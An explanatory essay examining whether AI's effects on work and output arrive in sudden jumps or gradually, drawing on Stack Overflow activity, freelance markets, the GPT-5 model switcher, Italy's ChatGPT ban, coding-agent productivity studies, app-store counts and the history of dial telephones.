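Two OpenAI launches came close to changing the product without changing the model. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, gave the public a chat interface to a kind of model that developers had been using for months. GPT-5's automatic switcher, launched in August 2025, brought reasoning models to people who had rarely selected them. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 provides the opposite test because it removed the product while the model stayed the same.

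### ChatGPT's older relatives

OpenAI (2022) said at launch that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. For ChatGPT, people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies from the model.

Before ChatGPT launched, developers could use a closely related model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI later counted as a GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI offered it through its API, the service that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post by an early user, dates the model's announcement to 15 March 2022, eight and a half months before ChatGPT. In an August incident notice, OpenAI (2022) reported that the model was failing intermittently under heavy use.

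Liam Fedus, who helped build ChatGPT, recalled in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the chatbot came from the same language model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January 2022. His team had added some conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit", and didn't want to oversell the result as a big advance.

So the underlying ability changed little, but ChatGPT was free and required no programming. OpenAI had also long forbidden many of the chatbots that outside developers might have built, so part of the overhang came from its own rules. Because OpenAI removed these obstacles together, the launch doesn't show how much the chat window contributed by itself.

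### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. When they ask ChatGPT instead, they post less on the site, so the weekly number of posts is an early sign of people changing how they work. The main event study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites from 48 weeks before ChatGPT's launch to 25 weeks after it. Two were Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and a Chinese counterpart, Segmentfault, chosen because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

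Six months after ChatGPT launched, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. Weekly posts had dropped from around 60,000 to 40,000. They had already been falling by about 7,000 a year, so nearly three years' worth of decline happened in six months. Experts and beginners both posted less, and votes per post hardly changed, which suggests that ChatGPT was replacing more than easy or careless questions.

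Posts fell gradually. The average fall over the six months was 15%, whereas an immediate and lasting drop of 25% would have averaged 25%, and a straight-line decline from zero to 25% would have averaged about 13%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the 15% average to a delayed start and gradual adoption. The weekly estimates in their preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), show a steady decline about eight weeks after the launch, which levelled off near 25% by the end of April 2023. The adoption-lag model gives roughly this curve for users who must first learn a tool.

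The preprint also separates changes in level from changes in slope for 69 programming languages and related topics, using a formula similar to the one for detecting steps. The slope turned downwards for most of them, particularly for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript. ChatGPT had probably learned these best because the web contains so much code written in them.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The preprint's estimate of the average fall is 15.6%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 25%. The true fall may be larger than estimated because some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

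Later data show that the levelling-off was temporary. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly counts of new questions from Stack Overflow's database.

| Year | New questions | Fall from the previous year | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | | |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 547,754 | 41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 389,864 | 49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 289,667 | 73% |

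The decline got faster every year in percentage terms, though it seems to slow down on a linear chart because each year's loss is smaller than the last. In July 2026 programmers asked 1,442 questions, 78% fewer than in July 2025 and over 99% fewer than in the site's busiest month, March 2014.

ChatGPT's launch can't explain all of the decline. The yearly count had already fallen by 28% between 2020 and 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderators. By 2025 programmers also had much better models, some of them built into their editors. The decline probably reinforced itself too, because questions get slower answers on a site with fewer visitors. The launch seems to have started a slide that later products and models continued. The largest percentage losses came years after the overhang had closed.

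None of these counts measures output, because a programmer who gets an answer in ten seconds instead of an hour may write more software or finish work earlier.

### Freelance work and Chegg

Clients on freelance websites hire people for single jobs, so they can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives high turnover and light regulation as reasons these markets react unusually quickly to new technology.

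The review describes a study that followed translators and web developers from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, translators completed fewer jobs and earned less on average, while web developers completed more and earned more. A likely reason is that clients could get a passable translation directly from ChatGPT but still needed someone to put a website together. *AI and Jobs* (2023), which covers the same two kinds of work on one platform, also counts the jobs clients filled in each market each week. After accounting for lasting differences between markets and for shocks that hit all of them at once, it finds that filled jobs fell in the markets where AI mainly replaced freelancers.

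Other researchers have measured demand through job advertisements. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall in postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate, compared with more manual work. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest declines in short-term jobs. Clients can hand these to a chatbot most easily because little depends on any one of them.

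In software, web developers gained work while advertisements for automatable coding fell. Both can be true because building a website involves more than the coding that ChatGPT could do, and each freelancer can complete more jobs even when clients advertise fewer. Yiu and colleagues, also cited in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that freelancers bid for fewer jobs and changed the kinds they applied for, so someone who lost one type of work could make up part of the loss with another.

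A 21% difference between two averages doesn't show whether demand dropped in the first week or slid for months. The freelance studies are good evidence of an effect within about a year, which is quick compared with Mansfield's coal and steel firms, but they don't establish that there was a sudden drop.

Some of the findings also don't concern abilities that existing models already had. Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall in postings for image creation, and Hui and colleagues found that image generators reduced the employment and earnings of artistic freelancers, including very good ones. Those generators were new models as well as new products, so the findings show how quickly clients can switch but provide little evidence about overhangs.

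The clearest step of the period was the fall in the share price of Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students. On 1 May 2023 its chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers, and by the end of the next day the shares had lost almost half their value. Slower customer growth is at most a change in the slope of a curve, but investors priced in years of expected losses in a day. Their forecasts changed suddenly, though students could have been leaving gradually.

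### The GPT-5 model switcher

OpenAI had offered reasoning models in ChatGPT for almost a year before GPT-5, but people had to pick them from a menu. With GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, the software chose between a quick answer and longer reasoning for each question. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted figures for daily use before and after the change, as reported in Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025).

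| Share using a reasoning model on a given day | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Subscribers to the Plus plan | 7% | 24% |

The figure of under 1% that Narayanan and Kapoor found depressing matches the share of free users who used reasoning on a typical day. Among subscribers, the share was still only 7%.

This is a step, and the fastest effect in any of these cases. It isn't purely a product change, though. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI called the new system its smartest model yet, so some people must have been trying it out of curiosity. Altman gave the figures to explain why he was raising the limits on how much reasoning people could use. The "after" figures cover three days at most.

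The meaning of "use" also changed. Before GPT-5, the figure counted people who had chosen a reasoning model, but afterwards it also included people whose questions the software had sent to one. Many of the new users hadn't really adopted reasoning models, and may have noticed only that answers took longer.

In its *ChatGPT release notes* for 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was removing automatic switching for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose "Thinking" from a menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report that the switcher had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning could take minutes. Reasoning also cost OpenAI more to run. The company said that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat, and it kept the switcher for Plus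 and Pro subscribers. In January 2026 it shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2, again because users preferred faster answers.

Free users later got a "Think" button, but it only makes OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model reason for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points out that free users no longer have access to the company's best reasoning models. OpenAI objected that Luna is still better than the model they had before.

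Both sides can cite this case as evidence. Those who expect jumps can point out that one product change, the switcher, more than tripled subscribers' daily use of reasoning, an ability they had been paying for but mostly ignoring. Narayanan and Kapoor also count the switcher as a success, but as evidence that AI companies have to do the slow work of building products and encouraging people to use them. Nobody has shown that output rose along with the use of reasoning.

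The reversal somewhat supports the gradual view. Some of the ability went unused because people did not think better answers were worth a few minutes' wait, and a product that hides the choice doesn't remove the wait. The reversal also created a good experiment, since free users lost automatic switching in December while Plus subscribers kept it. OpenAI could compare how often the two groups chose reasoning by hand before August and after December. If free users went back to under 1%, four months of better answers had not changed their habits.

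### Italy's ban

Italy's data-protection regulator halted ChatGPT in the country at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it about four weeks later. If ChatGPT had been raising people's output, Italians' output should have fallen relative to their neighbours'.

*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) makes this comparison, with programmers in France and Austria as the unaffected group. During the ban, Italian programmers were less likely to publish a new software release on any given day. Releases are closer to finished output than website questions or job advertisements, so this is the most direct evidence from ChatGPT's first months that it affected what people produced.

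But this is only one result, and taking a tool away doesn't simply undo the effect of introducing it. Programmers who have arranged their work around ChatGPT may lose a few days finding a VPN or another way to do the job, even if ChatGPT never made them faster. That disruption would reduce releases, as would a real loss of productivity. A four-week ban is too short to distinguish the two with much confidence, and a programmer can easily put off a release until the following month.

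### Where people could switch alone

The quick effects all appeared where one person could act without anyone's permission. A programmer could stop posting questions, a client could choose not to advertise a translation job, and a student could let a subscription lapse. The model switcher was faster still because it didn't require anyone to act. Nobody had to redesign a workplace or get a contract past a legal department, which are the kinds of changes Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take years.

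Besides being able to switch, people have to know that a capability exists and find it easy to use. ChatGPT's subscribers could select a reasoning model for almost a year, but on a typical day 93% of them didn't. For most of 2022, anyone willing to use the API could get much of what ChatGPT later offered. Even once both conditions were met, Stack Overflow's first decline took about five months to level off, although changing websites is one of the smallest changes people can make at work.

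Publicity is a rival explanation, since ChatGPT soon became famous. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention, according to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). So a chat format alone was not enough to excite people. Letting everyone try it for free may have been enough, in which case the publicity was partly a result of the product.

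The Stack Overflow comparison gives a better reason to doubt that publicity alone caused the decline. Programmers in Russia and China presumably heard about ChatGPT too, but had trouble getting access to it, and their sites lost less activity. Mathematicians in most countries could use it freely, but it was bad at math, and their sites also lost less activity. If excitement alone had drawn people away, all five sites should have suffered. Publicity may still have affected the timing, since a programmer who first heard of ChatGPT in January could not have switched in December.

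The pattern also partly reflects where researchers can find data. Stack Overflow and the freelance platforms produce detailed weekly records, but people act alone there. If a bank had reorganised its translation department around ChatGPT in early 2023, neither source would have recorded it. Most of the series also count things people stopped doing, such as asking a question or hiring a translator, and people can stop in a day. The Italian study is the exception. Software releases are also a natural place to look for the effect of coding agents.

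## Coding agents since 2025

Software is the hardest test of the view that habits and institutions keep AI's impact gradual. Programmers need no licence, few laws govern how they write code, and they can try a new tool on the day it comes out. AI models are also better at programming than at most other work. If finished output rises slowly even in software, it should rise at least as slowly in medicine or banking. A sudden rise in software would be weaker evidence about other industries, because they have obstacles that software lacks.

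### The change in late 2025

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in February 2025, and GitHub added an agent to Copilot, its coding assistant, the same month. In May, GitHub launched an agent that works on a task alone and returns a pull request, and OpenAI launched another, called Codex. Two better models followed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

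Around then, many experienced programmers stopped writing most of their code by hand. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Adam Tornhill, who had been programming for almost four decades when he wrote his last lines of code in late 2025. He has directed agents since. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (reprinted in Willison, 2026).

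By November, Claude Code had been available for nine months. If the right product was all that programmers lacked, their habits should have changed in the spring. Karpathy attributed the later change to the models, which he found more persistent and better at keeping long tasks coherent.

The models may not have improved suddenly either. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on programming tasks had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. The threshold model of adoption fits Willison's description, which Fowler also quoted, of models that got "incrementally better" until they crossed a line and many harder problems suddenly became feasible.

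Fowler gave some of the credit to Claude Code's harness, the software that lets the model open files and run commands. Programmers already had the harness, so they could use Opus 4.5's new abilities on the day Anthropic released the model, and little new overhang could build up.

### Whether programmers really worked faster

Programmers have misjudged how AI affects their speed before. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose which of those tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

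METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable because the trial lost the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. More developers than before refused to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

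The real gain was therefore probably larger than the trial measured, but the trial doesn't show how much larger, or whether it came suddenly. The method also gets worse as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents may again misjudge how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times.

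AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value, partly because people use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how long its engineers would have needed to write their Codex-assisted code by hand. It warns that these estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because the engineers would have built less without AI.

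On one question, the median respondent put AI's effect on value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Two figures a year apart can't distinguish a step in December from steady growth. The answers may also be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

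### From lines of code to releases

The most detailed evidence on output comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), in which Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot, and compared each developer's activity before and after they adopted an AI tool.

They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many people who were using AI privately. They also required each comparison developer to have opened a pull request on the matching day, because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, when they would have produced more anyway.

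To check the method, they applied it to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised commits by about 23%, which may reflect a real gain in productivity. The effects of AI agents were several times larger.

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents such as Claude Code, which work while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents, which work alone until they finish. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release here is a packaged version of a program with its own version number.

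| Output per developer | Autocomplete alone | Interactive agents alone | All generations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up effects from different groups of developers. For commits, autocomplete contributes about 40 percentage points, interactive agents bring the total to about 140%, and autonomous agents bring it to 180%. The 30% for releases includes only autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves.

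Some summaries compare figures from different columns. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, compare an eightfold increase in code, the figure for interactive agents alone, with the 30% rise in releases for all tools. For interactive agents, releases rise 20%. Their point still holds, since releases rise far less than code in every column.

Commits also responded faster than releases. They rose 259% in the first week with an interactive agent, as people experimented, then settled at roughly double their old level. Releases rose gradually over the months after adoption, with no initial jump. Both sides expected a step in the amount of code. The slow rise in releases fits the gradual view better, though it took months rather than the years that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest.

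These percentages are averages across people, so they overstate the effect on total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits similarly rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

Releases also rose unevenly, by 29% for people who adopted Claude Code but by close to zero for those who adopted Codex or used only GitHub's interactive agent. Most of the remaining developers in the group had adopted GitHub's autonomous agent and were using interactive ones as well. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled from the start, as Demirer and colleagues point out, so the difference doesn't prove that Claude Code is the better product.

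Because releases are so rare, the researchers could include only the 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters who had published at least one in the 11 weeks before adoption. The 20% figure therefore excludes anyone who published a first program because of AI.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues fitted a weak-link formula to the autocomplete results. They chose autocomplete because it speeds up only the writing of code, so any gain at a later stage must have carried through from there. The best fit had an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code arriving from one stage and the human effort added at the next. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%.

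By the same formula, if agents only wrote code faster, the 741% increase in lines would lead to about 32% more commits, 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases. The measured increases were 109%, 65% and 20%, so agents must also be helping with later stages, perhaps by summarising changes for reviewers. Autonomous agents help even further along the process, raising pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits.

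Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is highly simplified, and they have no direct measure of software quality. They also see only public projects, which leaves out most software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. In November 2025, they could identify only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent from public activity, although public work made up 73% of those people's use of the agent.

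### How much was overhang

Among all Claude Code adopters, the increase in commits fell from 186% in the first ten weeks to 140% in the next ten, then rose to 199% in weeks 21 to 30. The later rise might have happened because adopters got better at using the product or because the product got a better model.

To separate the effect of experience from that of better models, Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. They all gained experience at the same rate, so learning alone should have produced a fairly steady rise. Instead, the effect fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. The first users of autocomplete, in 2022, kept the same model for months, and their gains did not grow.

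Demirer and colleagues cite a study in which users of the code editor Cursor sent agents 44% more messages each week after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. The additional messages were mostly for more complex tasks.

So most of the late-2025 change probably came from better models inside products that programmers already had. The evidence is limited, because the early-adopter series covers only about four weeks after Opus 4.5 and Anthropic was also improving Claude Code. But it agrees with what Karpathy and Cherny said about their own work.

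Overhang better explains part of the earlier growth. On 3 June 2025 OpenAI gave Codex access to the internet, and the number of developers adopting it each week jumped. That number stayed at about the new level, with no comparable jump when GPT-5 arrived in August. A model that can look up documentation and download other people's code is much more useful than the same model without a connection. The product change seems to have caused the step in adoption, though OpenAI also widened access to Codex, which could have contributed. Nobody has measured a matching step in releases.

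### More apps, but no more use

The monthly numbers of merged pull requests and new public projects on GitHub rose roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024. Both began to climb faster around the start of 2025, when coding agents arrived, and pull requests sped up more than projects. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of public commits. Because individual developers adopted agents at different times, their separate jumps in output combined into a faster rise in the total, not a single sudden step.

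Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four online stores, where they could see whether the extra code reached customers.

| Store | New applications a month before agents spread | New applications a month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | about 60,000 |
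| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |

Numbers did not accelerate at the fourth store, SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. Growth in the Chrome store had begun in 2024, before agents were widely available, perhaps because browser extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to make a difference.

Apple's figures rose much more than the 20% or 30% in the developer study. One likely reason is that the stores include people publishing for the first time, whom that study left out. On this measure, finished output roughly doubled in little more than a year, and growth was still speeding up in 2026.

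But total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat at Apple and Google from 2024 to 2025 and fell at Chrome, where they had already been falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. At Chrome, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

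The extra apps may be poor, or there may be too many for the good ones to get noticed. People have limited time for apps, and the stores' search results and recommendations can show them only a few. Better models could help if the apps are poor, but if people can't find them or don't have time for them, better models may only add to the number of apps.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps did not match people's tastes any better. That may be slightly overstated, because if the number of launches doubles while the share that get ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps reach ten ratings than before. A few thousand people might each have found an app that suits them without adding much to the total.

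Business software, which makes up little of what the stores contain, may also behave differently. Companies buy it to do work that employees used to do, so it doesn't compete for leisure time as games do, and its total use has more room to grow.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, describes software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, execute the plan by designing and writing the program, and deliver it by testing it, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and answering for its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has shrunk the execution layer but left the other two largely unchanged.

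They argue that writing code was never the bottleneck. Before agents, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, depending on the study. If everything else takes as long as before, instant coding would raise output by about 10% at the low end and by more than 150% at the high end. The argument is much stronger for a senior engineer who spends the day in meetings than for someone who mostly writes code.

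Narayanan and Kapoor think that deciding is hard to automate because it requires knowledge of users, markets and a company's priorities. They add that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it for that too, so a company's advantage has to come from decisions that still need people. Delivery needs people because somebody must be accountable, and because AI is still too unreliable to ship important software unchecked. Even if AI became reliable, they say, society could use law and professional norms to keep people responsible. This last point is partly a recommendation, which a company in a hurry might not follow.

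Checking the code that agents write takes substantial work. In recorded sessions volunteered by open-source developers, only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. Code that people had accepted without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The volunteers may not be typical, but *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a similar experience from a senior engineer who wrote to Newport. In January he reported that Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. Months later he wrote that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him. He had found it hard to understand code he had not written, and easy to skip reviewing it. He went back to writing most of his code by hand.

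Willison (2026) disagrees with one part of the argument, saying that AI helps him decide and verify as well as write. But he says his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the agents' solution.

The essay also examines layoffs that companies or the press had linked to AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder attributed the cuts to new ways of working with AI. The company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an investor campaigned for lower costs, and many of the losses were in its augmented-reality division rather than among programmers generally. Intuit announced 3,000 cuts in May, and its chief executive said none of them had to do with AI.

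Narayanan and Kapoor add figures from New York State, which requires companies to give notice of mass layoffs and, since March 2025, to tick a box if automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may prefer to leave the box blank, but other evidence also suggests that AI already in use has caused fewer layoffs than people claim. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use.

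Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's impact, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. Firing engineers costs money and loses knowledge that the company needs to use AI well, so a firm that needs fewer people will usually hire more slowly instead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers has kept growing since ChatGPT's launch, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI.

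This is a fairly large kink. If employment grew by 2% a year instead of 5%, there would be about 8% fewer jobs after three years. The estimate leaves out self-employed people, so some of the missing workers may have started their own businesses. It also covers the years before agents, when programmers had only chatbots and autocomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the profession has not collapsed, but the estimate suggests that companies already need fewer engineers for each product than they would without AI.

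They expect demand to make up for this. When software gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and companies will hire more engineers if every new program still needs them to specify and check it. Better models might remove that need.

### Whether better models can take over the other stages

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may automate the outer layers next. Agents already affect pull requests more than a tool that only wrote code would. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a system in 2027 so good at AI research that a company would prefer it to the best human researchers. Such a system would have to choose projects and judge results as well as write code.

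METR's time horizons show how quickly the execute layer has improved. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was 4 hours and 50 minutes for Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The interval around that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

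Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by deciding what to build, so this is evidence for their view. However, it comes from a small number of tasks and from models that may soon be out of date.

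Ordinary work seems harder for AI than the benchmarks too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. The forecasts implied that by September 2026 AI would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculated that this task length was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

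Some tasks inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. Anthropic's models may also be far ahead of the other two companies'. Naam discusses both objections, but they are unlikely to fully explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The gap suggests that success on well-specified tasks is a poor guide to how much of a job AI can take over.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to confidential data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone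 has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

If this is right, research at Anthropic has sped up by far more than the 20% gain in releases on GitHub, even though it still depends on people's decisions and reviews. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic is also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, since its staff build the models and can reorganise their work around each new one. And the measure is how capable Anthropic's models are, not how much other companies get done with them.

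For software in general, the data on finished output and jobs mostly stop before the models of late 2026. The app-store counts and New York's layoff notices run to May, and the Federal Reserve estimate was out by June. The rise in Apple's counts shows that more people could finish and publish an app by then, but total use stayed flat, which gives no sign that AI had become much better at deciding which apps were worth making. Among people who adopted interactive agents in 2025, pull requests rose more than three times as much as releases. If later agents do take over review and delivery, releases should start to rise almost as fast as pull requests.

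## Whether institutions slow the effects or change in jumps themselves

Programmers can change their tools without asking anyone, so software is a poor place to study how institutions affect the pace of change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations, professions and regulators to spread AI's effects over decades. But a large organisation may prepare for years and then switch in a single night. If many organisations do this on different nights, total adoption still rises smoothly.

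### Telephone exchanges

In the early twentieth century, Americans usually needed an operator, almost always a young woman, to connect their telephone calls by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2% of the country's working women had this job. Mechanical switching replaced them by letting callers dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, searched the archives of AT&T, which dominated the industry, and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city changed over. They then compared those dates with census records of people's jobs.

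The changeover to dial telephones took only a few minutes, while engineers cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected them to the machines that replaced it. But the telephone company had usually spent two or three years getting regulatory approval, preparing the equipment, handing out dial telephones and drawing up new directories. In cities of up to 100,000 people, it typically switched everyone at once.

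After a city's changeover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%. The census takes place only every ten years, so it can't show whether they lost their jobs that week or over the following months. Still, the company had little reason to keep operators once their switchboard was disconnected.

Nationally, the change to dial telephones was slow. AT&T installed its first ones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. In its Bell system, 32% of telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, a rise of about 3 percentage points a year. Around 1940, congressional hearings raised the fear that machines would take over telephone service completely "in a few years". AT&T converted its last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

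Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, rule out several explanations for the six-decade delay. AT&T had plenty of capital, understood the technology and made its own equipment. The Depression and the Second World War slowed installation, but not for long enough to explain the delay.

Replacing the operators was difficult partly because their work affected pricing, billing, accounting and customer relations, so AT&T had to change these too, much as factory owners had to rearrange their factories around electric motors. The machines also paid for themselves only in larger places. Each new subscriber adds a possible connection to every existing one, so an exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Manual switching became unmanageable in big cities but still worked well in small towns, where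 AT&T waited to automate until the equipment improved or the town grew.

### Whether a shared release date brings the jumps together

AI companies can avoid some of this delay because nobody has to install a machine in each town. But a release only makes the product available, as with AT&T's equipment, and each firm still has to choose when to switch. The costs of integrating and testing an agent don't shrink in proportion to firm size, so large firms may again find it worthwhile to switch first.

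How widely the dates spread probably depends on the task. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast technologies that fit into existing work with those that require a new system around them. Software that detects fraudulent payments fits in fairly easily. Unless a robot waiter can take orders, clear tables and bring the bill in time with the kitchen, the restaurant has to reorganise. Antibiotics and vaccines spread quickly in the mid-twentieth century because doctors didn't have to change their practice much.

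A simultaneous release should therefore bring the jumps closest together in work that needs little reorganisation. In other work, the jumps should still be spread out, but over a shorter period. If AI cut that period from almost 60 years to five, the national curve would be very steep by historical standards but would still show no step in any one quarter.

### More software flaws than people could fix

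In 2026 AI suddenly increased the work of people who repair software. By mid-November they faced more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use to break into a system), over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

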